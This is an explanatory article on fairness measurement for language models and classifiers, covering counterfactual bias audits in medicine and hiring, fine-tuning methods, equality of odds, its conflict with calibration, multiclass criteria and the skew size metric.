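# Fine-tuning language models to reduce group disparities: equality of odds, skew size and the trade-offs

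## Group disparities and what fine-tuning changes

A large language model generates text piece by piece, following patterns in the large body of writing it was trained on. Hospitals are piloting such models for triage, and employers use them to screen job applications. In both settings the model is given a description of a person, and its answer may vary with that person's gender or ethnicity when it should not. A group disparity is a difference in a model's performance, or in the errors it makes, between groups defined by an attribute such as gender or ethnicity. One way to narrow it is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

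One question from the United States medical licensing exam describes a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has had ringing in his ears for two days. He had his first course of chemotherapy a week ago, and a test finds hearing loss. The examinee must choose how the drug that caused these symptoms acts against the cancer: by inhibiting the proteasome, stabilising microtubules, generating free radicals or cross-linking DNA. The drug is cisplatin, which works by cross-linking DNA. The reasoning doesn't depend on who the patient is, so a researcher can rewrite the patient's description without changing the answer. A neutral version leaves out the attribute ("a 67-year-old patient"), while a counterfactual version changes only the stated gender or ethnicity.

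Xiao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AMQA*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o the same question about how a cancer drug works, once with a White male patient and once with a Black male patient. The model named cisplatin both times, but it chose DNA cross-linking for the White man and free radicals for the Black man. The patients' backgrounds also differed. The White man lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally recognised cancer centre. The Black man is confused about his treatment, and his insurance has ruled out certain standard regimens, which gives a reader some reason to doubt that he received the usual drug. Another model wrote these backgrounds, under instructions to help the answering model in one version and mislead it in the other. The different answers therefore can't be attributed to race alone. Misleading backgrounds also affect how to interpret the gaps of 14.9 points by race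 and 10.9 by gender that Xiao and colleagues measured in GPT-4.1, the least biased of their five models.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, created clean pairs of cases by changing only the line that describes the patient, such as "a 38-year-old Black woman".

Suppose a model answers 100 medical cases, each in a male and a female version. If it gets 80 of the male versions right and 70 of the female ones, there is a gap in accuracy, the share of correct answers. If it gets 80 right in both, accuracy is equal, but the 20 mistakes about men might send patients to urgent care unnecessarily, while the 20 about women send home patients who needed it. Comparing accuracy would not reveal that the errors about women are more dangerous.

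### Performance and stereotyped text

Both of those disparities concern whether answers are right or wrong, whereas a stereotyped association is a tendency in the model's text to connect, say, nursing with women. One can occur without the other, as an experiment in *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) shows. Each test sentence contains two occupations and a pronoun. In half of the sentences, the pronoun can refer to only one of the occupations, so there is a correct answer. In the other half, it can refer to either, so the model's choice reveals only its associations.

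On the clear sentences, Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, was right 94% of the time when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the job and 67% when it did not. A few worked examples in the prompt raised these figures to 99.6% and 94.1%, shrinking the gap from 28 points to under 6. The examples changed almost nothing on the ambiguous sentences, where how often the model picked an occupation still differed by an average of 46 points between sentences with "he" and sentences with "she". The examples probably helped the model use the information in clear sentences to override the stereotype. Ambiguous sentences lack that information, so the stereotype still affected the model's choices.

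Researchers disagree about how well the associations in a model predict its behaviour on a task. Most earlier studies, which fine-tuned an older type of model, found weak links. Sivakumar and colleagues found strong ones after prompting, with correlations of at least 0.94 across occupations, and they suspect that the earlier results were distorted by measuring associations and behaviour on different scales. Whichever is right, a developer who wants to improve both has to measure both. In medicine, *Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, 2026) tested six models and found that the one whose answers changed most often with race and sex was not the one with the most stereotyped explanations, though another model did all the judging. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024), whose fine-tuning experiment had mixed results for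 gender and ethnicity, also found that the gender slant of explanations changed while accuracy did not. In hiring, *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in nearly a million résumé summaries, where the facts were largely stable across applicants' names but the evaluative wording shifted subtly.

### Real groups and counterfactual versions

Accuracy combines two kinds of mistake, missed cases and false alarms, that matter differently. The true positive rate is the share of people with a condition whom the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom it flags. The base rate is how common the condition is in the group.

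Different base rates alone can make a model look uneven. Suppose 200 of 1,000 men with chest pain are having a heart attack, as are 100 of 1,000 women with chest pain. A model with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes flags 240 men, of whom 160 are ill, and 170 women, of whom 80 are ill. Two-thirds of the flagged men are ill, but fewer than half of the flagged women are, even though both rates are the same for men and women.

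The rates can also differ without any unequal treatment. Suppose patients have either a clear presentation, where 90% are ill, or a vague one, where 40% are ill. A model assigns exactly these probabilities and flags every patient who is more likely ill than not, without using the patient's group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear presentations | 50 | 20 |
| Vague presentations | 50 | 80 |
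| Patients who are ill | 65 | 50 |
| Ill patients flagged | 45 | 18 |
| True positive rate | 69% | 36% |
| False positive rate | 14% | 4% |

The model misses far more of the illness in group B, purely because more of that group's cases are vague. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) examined when an ideal model, one that returns the true probability of the outcome given its inputs, must have the same true and false positive rates across groups. Of the group differences they considered, only one guaranteed equal rates. In that case, the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both, and group membership is not among the model's inputs. Equal rates can also be misleading, because if the records misrepresent one group's illness, a model can predict the records well while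 predicting the patients' actual illness badly.

Counterfactual versions of a case avoid these difficulties. The male and female versions share the same symptoms and correct answer, so case mix and base rate are equal by construction, and any systematic difference in the model's answers must come from the changed words. But the method works only where the attribute is medically irrelevant, which is why Benkirane and colleagues excluded cases about pregnancy and women's health. It also measures how a model reacts to the word "woman", which is narrower than how well it serves women, whose illnesses may present differently.

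Many models also give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so a count of changed answers means little without a baseline count of how many change when the same model is rerun on the same prompts.

### Recent evidence

That last point affects how to interpret *EQUITRIAGE*, a large audit of emergency triage by Young and Matthews (2026), who also wrote the pain study. They built 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston hospital's records, swapping the patient's gender and first name within each pair, and had five models assign each case one of five urgency levels. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the assignments changed, depending on the model.

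Those percentages overstate the effect of gender. Young and Matthews also ran the cases with name, age and gender removed, which should make the two texts in each pair nearly identical. DeepSeek-V3.1's share of changed assignments barely fell, from 12.0% to 11.9%, so most of the changes look like instability. But when name and gender were visible, the changes gave the woman the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the man, and this ratio fell to 1.00 when they were removed. For chest pain, the woman got the less urgent level in 91 pairs and the man in 10. That imbalance is hard to attribute to chance and is the audit's best evidence of a disparity that harms women. Gemini-3-Flash showed a weaker imbalance in the same direction (1.34), but it was sensitive to wording in general. Replacing one name with another of the same gender and race changed 18.5% of its assignments, in runs through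 a different provider.

In the pain study, by contrast, none of the 1,386 comparisons between patients of different race or sex, across 17 models, remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Pain ratings agreed to within one point on a ten-point scale. The evidence is strong for ratings but much weaker for opioid recommendations, where the first part of the study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The proprietary models tested were also the small, cheap ones.

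Disparities persist in hiring, but many have reversed direction. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of résumés that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, advanced White-sounding names 2.12 points more often than Black-sounding ones and men 1.92 points more often than women. Every later model showed either no significant racial gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favour of Black-sounding names. Ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. Yet *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an audit of six freely downloadable models, found lower scores for women when the job advert used "agentic" language, meaning words associated with drive and independence. A developer who fine-tunes against an assumed bias, without first measuring which group the model favours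 on the task at hand, could easily widen the disparity.

### How fine-tuning works

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the program multiplies and adds to turn an input into a probability for each possible next piece of text. Fine-tuning changes those numbers. Each training example pairs an input, such as the bladder cancer case, with the desired output, here the letter for DNA cross-linking. The current weights might give that letter a probability of 0.3. A formula called the loss turns the probability into a penalty, usually its negative natural logarithm. The penalty is about 1.20 for a probability of 0.3 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9.

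The training program then calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

The learning rate sets the size of each step. The program repeats the step over batches of examples, often passing through the whole set two or three times. Benkirane and colleagues used 1,409 examples to train their model to answer multiple-choice questions.

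The standard fine-tuning loss is an average over all examples and does not take groups into account. If nine in ten examples describe men, the loss can fall while the model gets no better on women. Developers who want to narrow a gap therefore change the mix of examples or add a penalty for the gap to the loss. Because the model uses the same weights for every group, an update that improves its answers about one group may also change its answers about another.

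Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing power. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The weights sit in large grids, or matrices. For a matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA leaves W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A:

adapted matrix = W + BA

If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 numbers in total, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the original. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for fine-tuning and restricts the change to a narrow set of adjustments. Whether the result is fairer still depends on the training examples and the loss.

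Prompting changes a model's input without changing its weights. It is easy to try, but its effects are erratic. When Young and Matthews told the triage models to disregard demographics, DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12, and Gemini's fell from 1.34 to 1.10. But in GPT-4.1-Nano, the share of assignments that differed within a pair rose from 9.9% to 38.1%.

A third option is to adjust the output without changing the input or the weights. A hospital could lower the risk score at which it flags women until their true positive rate matches men's, or run each case in a male and a female version and combine the two answers. Separate thresholds require the system to know each patient's group, and running both versions doubles the computation. Neither method corrects a slanted explanation, because a threshold acts on a score and not on prose. Fine-tuning can change both the explanation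 and the answer if the developer has access to the weights or to a provider's fine-tuning service.

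## How equality of odds is defined and calculated

A developer who fine-tunes a model to narrow a gap between groups needs to measure that gap before and after training. Equality of odds compares the groups' rates of missed illness and false alarms separately, whereas accuracy combines both kinds of error.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed the condition under the name "equalized odds". Let Y be the true outcome, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the person's group. Equality of odds holds if Ŷ and A are independent given Y. In other words, among people with the same true answer, each prediction is equally likely in every group. For a yes-or-no outcome, with 1 for yes, this means that any two groups a and b satisfy two equations:

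P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

The upper line sets the groups' true positive rates equal, and the lower line does the same for their false positive rates. The "odds" in the name are these two rates. A model that is always right meets the condition even if one group is ill more often than the other.

Suppose a model screens 100 patients from each of two groups, and half of each group is ill.

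| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 45 of 50 | 35 of 50 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 15 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| True positive rate | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Accuracy | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Accuracy is the same for both groups, but their true positive rates differ by 0.2, as do their false positive rates. The model misses three times as many ill patients in group B and raises three times as many false alarms in group A. When half the cases are positive, accuracy is the average of the true positive rate and one minus the false positive rate, so group A's extra detections offset its extra false alarms.

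### Related criteria

Equal accuracy is therefore a separate criterion, which this model satisfies. Several others have similar names.

Hardt and colleagues also defined equal opportunity, a weaker condition that requires only the true positive rates to be equal across groups. They meant it for cases where Y = 1 is the desirable outcome. In lending, it requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one whatever their group, but it doesn't restrict how the lender treats people who would default. The model in the table fails this condition because its true positive rates differ by 0.2.

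Demographic parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group, whatever the true answers are. Here the shares are 0.6 and 0.4. Hardt and colleagues objected that a lender could satisfy demographic parity by choosing the same percentage of applicants from each group, but qualified ones from one and unqualified ones from the other. They also objected that if the groups differ in how often the outcome occurs, it rules out even a perfect model, which makes it a poor fit for most diagnosis.

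Calibration concerns the true outcomes of people who receive the same prediction. A risk score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, 30% of the people who score 0.3 turn out to be ill, and likewise for every other score. The nearest equivalent for yes-or-no predictions is predictive parity, which requires the share of flagged people who are ill to be the same in each group. The table shows shares of 0.75 and 0.875, so the model fails this too. An ill patient has most reason to care about the true positive rate, whereas a doctor looking at a flag wants to know how often flags are right.

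Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify which measure to use. They argue that equality of odds and predictive parity are both typically relevant in medicine, but that clinicians do not need equal rates of predicted illness across groups.

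### Largest gap and average gap

Exact equality almost never occurs in real data, so studies report how far a model is from it. One common measure is the largest difference between any two groups in either of the two rates, which is 0.2 in the example.

Another is the average odds difference. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, define it as half the sum of the difference in false positive rates and the difference in true positive rates, and then drop the sign:

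½ × [(0.1 − 0.3) + (0.7 − 0.9)] = −0.2, reported as 0.2

The average odds difference is calculated by averaging the differences in the two rates before taking the absolute value, so differences with opposite signs cancel. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1 for men, but 0.7 and 0.3 for women. Both rates are worse for women, and accuracy is 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women, yet the average odds difference is zero. Comparing accuracy would reveal this gap, although it did not reveal the one in the first example. Studies can avoid the problem by reporting both rates for every group.

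### Meeting the condition after training

A developer can impose equality of odds on a trained model without retraining it. The method of Hardt and colleagues needs only the model's prediction and the person's group, and it changes some predictions at random. For each group, it sets the probability that a flagged person stays flagged and the probability that an unflagged person becomes flagged. The expected error and the two rates vary linearly with these probabilities, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, finds the best combination.

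For the model in the table, the most accurate solution cancels one in six of group A's flags and adds a flag for one in six of group B's unflagged patients. Group A's true and false positive rates each fall by a sixth, from 0.9 to 0.75 and from 0.3 to 0.25. Group B's true positive rate rises by a sixth of 0.3, from 0.7 to 0.75, and its false positive rate rises by a sixth of 0.9, from 0.1 to 0.25. This equalizes the odds but lowers accuracy from 0.8 to 0.75 in both groups.

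Few hospitals would want to cancel warnings at random. If the model outputs a risk score, developers can generally achieve equal opportunity without randomness by setting a separate threshold for each group. Equality of odds requires both the true and false positive rates to match, and sometimes no pair of thresholds does this without flagging everyone or no one. The developer then has to choose randomly between two thresholds for some patients. Either way, the result can be no better than the model's performance for the group it predicts worst. Hardt and colleagues recommend the adjustment only when better data and features are no longer an option.

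*Blackbox Postprocessing for Multiclass Fairness* (Putzel and Lee, 2022) extended the method to outcomes with more than two classes and tested it in 936 adjustments on synthetic data with three classes. When the program minimised plain error, 30% of the solutions stopped predicting at least one class, a failure that a fairness score alone would not show. Giving more weight to rare combinations of group and class reduced that share to 0.2%, with some loss of overall accuracy.

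These methods assume that the system knows each person's group when it makes a prediction. Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, removed that assumption and designed their method for commercial language models that outsiders can reach only through an interface. One of their tasks is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with race as the attribute. The procedure has three steps:

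1. Ask the model whether the income is above $50,000. Then ask what the person's race is, supposing the income is above that line, and again supposing it is below.
2. Record the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, and combine them into one number for each pairing of income and race. With two income levels and five racial categories, that makes ten numbers per person.
3. Correct those numbers against labelled examples, and train a small separate classifier on them under a fairness constraint such as equality of odds.

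The procedure does not change the language model. Xian and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, and it generally balanced accuracy and fairness better than leaving the predictions alone. Its advantage is greatest when data are scarce. On one income dataset, it beat the alternatives with fewer than 1,000 training examples, but its performance levelled off with more, and classifiers trained on the original data overtook it.

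The method guesses people's race or sex instead of asking for it, which some institutions may find no more acceptable. Leaving out the guess usually made the results worse. One exception was inferring occupations from biographies, where the person's sex could already be predicted from the probabilities for the 28 occupations with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for men and women) of 88%. The developer also needs labelled examples that record group membership, and either access to the model's answer probabilities or the budget to sample each answer many times.

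### The conflict with calibration

If base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model cannot satisfy both equality of odds and calibration, even though both seem like properties a fair model should have.

The conflict became famous through COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica correctly reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally predictive for both groups.

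Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this was no accident. Take two groups of 1,000 patients, with 500 ill patients in one and 200 in the other, and a model that gives everyone a risk score from 0 to 1. The proof has three premises:

1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. Ill patients have the same average score in both groups. Call it y.
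3. Healthy patients have the same average score in both groups. Call it x.

Premises 2 and 3 carry equality of odds over to scores. Calibration fixes the total score in each group: ten patients who score 0.3 contribute 3 points to the total, and three of them are ill. Adding up over all the scores, the total must equal the number of ill patients. Splitting each total into the part from ill patients and the part from healthy ones gives one equation per group:

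500y + 500x = 500

200y + 800x = 200

The upper equation simplifies to x = 1 − y, and the lower one to x = (1 − y)/4. Both can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if ill patients average 0.8, healthy patients must average 0.2 in the group with more illness and 0.05 in the other. The conflict disappears in only one other case, when the base rates are equal and the two equations are therefore identical.

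Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived the corresponding result for yes-or-no predictions from a single formula. With p for the base rate, PPV for the share of flagged people who are true positives, and TPR and FPR for the two rates:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p is not, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. With equal PPV and TPR, this difference would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

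The disagreement is over which premise to give up, and Chouldechova leans towards giving up calibration in at least some cases. Keeping PPV exactly equal while matching the false positive rates would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders. But if PPV may differ a little between the groups, by 0.05 for example, a wide range of error rates becomes possible. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' proof that even approximate versions of the three premises force a model towards one of the two exceptions. Their theorem describes what happens as the tolerance approaches zero, and a tolerance of 0.05 can still leave a wide range of options.

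Calibration may also be a weak safeguard. According to *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), models often satisfy it automatically when their data contain enough clues to group membership, and a lender can manipulate it. A lender who scores applicants only by neighbourhood may be perfectly calibrated, because each score matches the local default rate, and still turn away creditworthy people in poor areas. This resembles redlining, the old practice of refusing loans to whole districts.

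There is still a good case for keeping calibration, which requires a score to mean the same risk in every group. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if a score of 0.3 means a 20% risk for women and a 40% risk for men, a doctor has a reason to treat men and women with the same score differently. Which errors matter most depends on how the prediction is used. In sentencing, where a flag leads to a heavier penalty, unequal false positive rates mean that more people in one group are punished for crimes they will not commit. If a flag only leads to an extra check-up, false alarms do less damage and missed cases become the main worry.

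Counterfactual tests mostly avoid the conflict between equality of odds and calibration. Their groups have equal base rates by construction, so a developer can narrow the odds gap on such a test without having to give up calibration there. The conflict returns when the model is used on real patients from groups with different base rates.

### More than two classes

The definition by Hardt and colleagues already covers any number of classes, since it only requires predictions to be independent of the group given the true answer. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) expresses this as a requirement that, for every true class y and predicted class z, the probability of predicting z when the truth is y is the same in all groups. These probabilities form a table called a confusion matrix, with correct predictions on the diagonal and each type of error in its own cell.

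Studies often use a weaker criterion. Suppose a triage model assigns patients to emergency care, urgent care or home, and the test set has 100 men and 100 women for each level of true need. Each cell gives the number of men, then the number of women.

| True need | Sent to emergency | Sent to urgent care | Sent home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 80 / 80 | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 |
| Urgent care | 5 / 15 | 80 / 80 | 15 / 5 |
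| Home | 15 / 5 | 5 / 15 | 80 / 80 |

Among patients who need emergency care, the model sends home three times as many women as men. Yet it passes a test that compares only the diagonals of the groups' confusion matrices, which Putzel and Lee call multiclass equality of opportunity. It also passes their "classwise" version, which also requires each class to make up the same share of the errors in every group.

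The model even passes the common shortcut of comparing one class with all the rest. If "home" is the positive answer, the model wrongly sends home 20 of the 200 men who need care and 20 of the 200 women who do. Error rates for men and women are also equal when either of the other two classes is the positive answer. Grazioso and colleagues warn that this shortcut merges different kinds of patient into one comparison group and can hide disparities between them. When the shortcut does detect a problem, it may attribute it to the wrong class. Albuquerque, Schrouff and colleagues (2024) note in *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* that when a model mistakes female doctors for nurses and male doctors for surgeons, the gap appears under nurses and surgeons.

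The triage model fails only the full, cell-by-cell condition, with a largest gap of 0.1. Again, there are different ways to combine many cells into one figure. *Biased Heritage* (2025) takes the largest difference between groups and then averages across classes. An average over all nine cells here would be 0.067. A maximum is more sensitive than an average but also noisier. In the occupation task, which has 28 classes and so 784 cells, Xian and colleagues report a largest gap of 0.49 for their most accurate classifier. In a rare occupation, a few people could produce a gap that large.

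Papers differ in the names they use for multi-class criteria as well as in their summaries. Grazioso and colleagues say equal opportunity cannot be generalised beyond two classes, and they use "diagonal equality" for the condition that Putzel and Lee name after equal opportunity. Readers of a multi-class study therefore need the formula to know which condition it uses.

### Multiple-choice tests and the accuracy range

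If the letters A to D are treated as the classes in a four-option medical exam, no class has a fixed meaning, and none is the "positive" answer in the way that "ill" is. B might stand for cross-linking DNA in one question and for a blood test in the next. Researchers also shuffle the options, because models can favour certain positions.

One could still fill in a confusion matrix of answer letters, but it would contain little information about medicine. After shuffling, a model with no favourite position that gets 80% of questions right will pick the correct letter about 80% of the time, whichever letter that is, and each wrong letter about 7% of the time. Comparing these rates between groups therefore mostly compares accuracy, and any other difference reflects a preference for certain positions. If each answer is instead marked right or wrong, there are no negative cases from which to calculate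 a false positive rate, and the only rate left is the share of correct answers.

A figure labelled "equality of odds" in a multiple-choice study may be an accuracy range, the highest group accuracy minus the lowest. Benkirane and colleagues describe their measure as covering positive and negative outcomes, but the figures they report match accuracy ranges. The accuracy range is reasonable to report, and *MIFair* (2026) notes that overall accuracy extends naturally to many classes, but the range does not measure equality of odds. For the screening model at the start of this section, the range is zero and the odds gap is 0.2.

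The range also tends to grow with the number of groups, even when no real difference exists. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for every group and each group gets its own random set of 400 questions, chance moves each group's measured accuracy by about 2 points either way. The expected range is then about 2.3 points for two groups and 4.7 for five. Giving every group the same questions reduces the noise, but more groups still produce a wider range. An ethnicity range over five categories is therefore not directly comparable with a gender range over two.

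A study could recover some of the lost information by labelling each option according to its effect on the patient, such as delaying treatment or treating too aggressively. The errors would then mean the same thing even after the options are shuffled.

### Biased labels and unequal harms

All these rates are calculated as if the recorded answers were correct. Suppose 100 men and 100 women have had heart attacks, and doctors recorded 90 of the men's but only 70 of the women's. A model that reproduces the records exactly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both sexes, so it satisfies equality of odds. But it misses 10 of the men and 30 of the women who had heart attacks.

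Chouldechova raises the same problem about COMPAS. The tool is meant to predict reoffending, but the data include only the offences that came to light. In the statistics she cites, American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If the police catch one group's offenders more often, the error rates are wrong for both groups. Hardt and colleagues accept the point and advise checking carefully how the outcome was measured. Exam questions are less prone to this problem because experts set the answers, though the experts may have had a typical male presentation in mind when they wrote the cases.

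Even with perfect labels, the rates do not show why a gap exists. Hardt and colleagues demonstrated this with two lending scenarios. In one, the score relies on race or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the other, it relies only on income, which differs between the races and directly affects repayment. The statistical relationship between race, score and repayment is the same in both scenarios, so no test that uses only those three can tell them apart. They therefore present their condition as a way to find possible problems, not as proof of fairness or unfairness. A counterfactual test can separate the scenarios, because a score that relies only on income stays the same when only the stated race changes.

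A further objection is that the measure doesn't account for how serious an error is. In the screening example, both rates differ by 0.2, but a missed illness is usually worse than a false alarm. If it is ten times as bad, group A's 5 misses and 15 false alarms add up to 65 units of harm, while group B's 15 misses and 5 false alarms add up to 155. The weights are also contentious. In the estimates for reoffending that Chouldechova cites, a missed case is anywhere from 2.6 to more than 15 times as bad as a false alarm.

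This objection is weaker against the full condition than against its summaries. If every cell of the confusion matrix is equal across groups, patients with the same true need face the same expected harm in each group, however each type of error is weighted. But a summary such as a largest gap of 0.1 could mean that a model sends more women with emergencies home, or only that it sends more healthy women to urgent care. No set of classes captures every difference in harm, either. For example, two models might each miss 10% of heart attacks in women, but one might miss the deadliest ones.

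## How skew size is defined, calculated and read

Skew size is another way to reduce a confusion matrix with many cells to one number. Albuquerque and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 as SkewSize. They wanted to detect models that are equally accurate for each group but make stereotyped mistakes.

The motivating example for skew size compares two hypothetical image classifiers that guess people's occupations. Both recognise the same share of doctors, so accuracy does not reveal how their errors differ. One model's wrong answers are similar for men and women, while the other tends to call female doctors nurses and male doctors surgeons. The stereotyping model is more accurate on biologists, even though it mistakes women for teachers and men for scientists or bankers, so a developer who chose by accuracy could easily pick the more biased model.

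To calculate skew size, an analyst first measures how strongly the predictions depend on the group within each true class, such as doctors. This measure is the class's effect size. The analyst then calculates how lopsided the distribution of effect sizes is across all the classes.

### The effect size of one class

Suppose the stereotyping model sees 100 male and 100 female doctors.

| Predicted occupation | Men | Women | Expected for each sex |
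|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nurse | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 20 | 0 | 10 |

The expected counts are those that would occur if predictions did not depend on gender. The model answers "nurse" 20 times and half the doctors are women, so 10 of those answers should fall on women and 10 on men. The chi-squared statistic adds up how far the observed counts are from the expected ones:

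χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

The two "doctor" cells contribute nothing. Each of the other four contributes 10²/10 = 10, so χ² is 40. With twice as many doctors and the same proportions it would be 80, which makes it unsuitable for comparing classes of different sizes. Cramér's V corrects for this:

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

N is the number of people, and k is the smaller of the number of groups and the number of different predictions. Here N is 200 and k is 2, so V = √(40/200) = 0.45. V is 0 when predictions are unrelated to the group and 1 when the association is complete. Albuquerque and colleagues call the divisor k − 1 the "degrees of freedom", but in a chi-squared test that term normally means a different number, which is 2 here. Using 2 would give V = 0.32, but their code uses k − 1.

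A model satisfies equality of odds if Cramér's V is 0 in every true class. The triage model in the previous section, which sent more women than men home when they needed emergency care, has a V of 0.22 at each of the three levels of need.

When two equally large groups have the same accuracy, V cannot exceed the square root of the error rate. The 0.45 for doctors is the highest possible value at 80% accuracy, and V reaches it because every mistake follows the stereotype. At 95% accuracy the highest possible value is 0.22, which Albuquerque and colleagues would class as a small effect. That label is reasonable if V is read as a measure of how many people the bias affects, but a developer who sees 0.22 might not realise that gender completely determines which mistake the model makes.

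V also rises when accuracy differs between the groups. If a model recognises 90 of 100 male doctors and 70 of 100 female ones, and calls all the others nurses, V is 0.25. V does not show which group gets which mistake. A model that called the men nurses and the women surgeons would also score 0.45, and one would have to look at the table to see the difference.

A further problem with counterfactual versions is that V compares only the totals for each group. Suppose changing "man" to "woman" moves ten patients from urgent care to home and another ten from home to urgent care. The totals stay the same, so V is 0, even though changing the gender altered 20 answers. Counting the pairs whose answers differ, and comparing that with the number of answers that change when the same prompts are rerun, would show these changes.

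### From effect sizes to one score

Skewness is a standard measure of how asymmetric a set of numbers is. Skew size is the skewness of the effect sizes:

skew size = average of (V − mean)³ / [average of (V − mean)²]^(3/2)

Suppose the effect sizes are 0.45 for doctors, 0.25 for writers, and 0.05 each for biologists and teachers. Their mean is 0.20, so the deviations are 0.25, 0.05, −0.15 and −0.15. The cubes of these deviations average 0.00225 and their squares average 0.0275. Raising 0.0275 to the power 3/2 gives 0.00456, and 0.00225 divided by 0.00456 is 0.49.

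The equation printed in the paper uses sums where the formula above uses averages, which makes the result smaller by a factor of the square root of the number of classes. With four classes the factor is 2, so the example would score 0.25.

The printed equation can't give a score above 1 in magnitude, because the sum of the cubed deviations can't be larger than the sum of the squared deviations raised to the power 3/2. Yet Albuquerque and colleagues report scores of 1.205 and 1.255, because the code in their appendix uses the skewness function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, which takes averages instead of sums. Both scores come from a test with 273 classes, where the two methods differ by a factor of about 16.5, so the printed equation would give 0.076 instead of 1.255. Scores calculated from the printed equation therefore aren't comparable with the published ones.

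### Experiments with shapes and backgrounds

Albuquerque and colleagues began with a bias they created themselves. They used dSprites, a collection of simple images of three shapes, in red, green and blue. They removed all green examples of one shape from the training data, trained an image classifier to name the shape, and tested it on every combination of shape and color. They repeated this for each shape.

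The effect size of the altered shape was about 0.70 every time, and no other shape's exceeded 0.04. With 5,000 green examples left in the training data, the altered shape's effect size was 0.25, and with 2,000 it was 0.49. Effect size therefore showed which class had been altered and rose with the strength of the bias.

The accuracy figures imply that the value of 0.70 comes from a classifier that failed on nearly all green examples of the altered shape and almost nothing else. With three colours and three predicted shapes, k − 1 is 2, and a complete failure of this kind gives √(1/2), or 0.71. If the classifier had predicted only two different shapes, k − 1 would be 1 and the same failure would score 1, the maximum. This problem arises only for attributes with more than two groups, so it matters more for ethnicity than for a comparison of men and women. An analyst should check that k is the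 same before comparing effect sizes between classes.

The experiment also compared effect size with equality of odds, calculated for each shape against the other two. When the first shape was the altered one, its reported odds gap was only 0.04, while the gaps for the other two were 0.48 and 0.20. Albuquerque and colleagues conclude that equality of odds spreads the signal over the classes the model confuses with the affected one.

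That conclusion is too strong. With the third shape altered, its own odds gap was the largest, at 0.48. More importantly, equality of odds includes the true positive rate, which for the altered shape was close to 1 in red and blue and close to 0 in green. The gap should therefore have been nearly 1, so the reported 0.04 can't include that difference. The experiment shows that effect size finds the affected class, but not that a full calculation of equality of odds would miss it.

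In the doctor example, by contrast, accuracy is equal and the criticism holds. Comparing one class with all the rest shows the gap only under "nurse" and "surgeon", whereas a cell-by-cell comparison would show it among the doctors, as V does. The result depends on whether the analyst groups the errors by true class or by predicted class.

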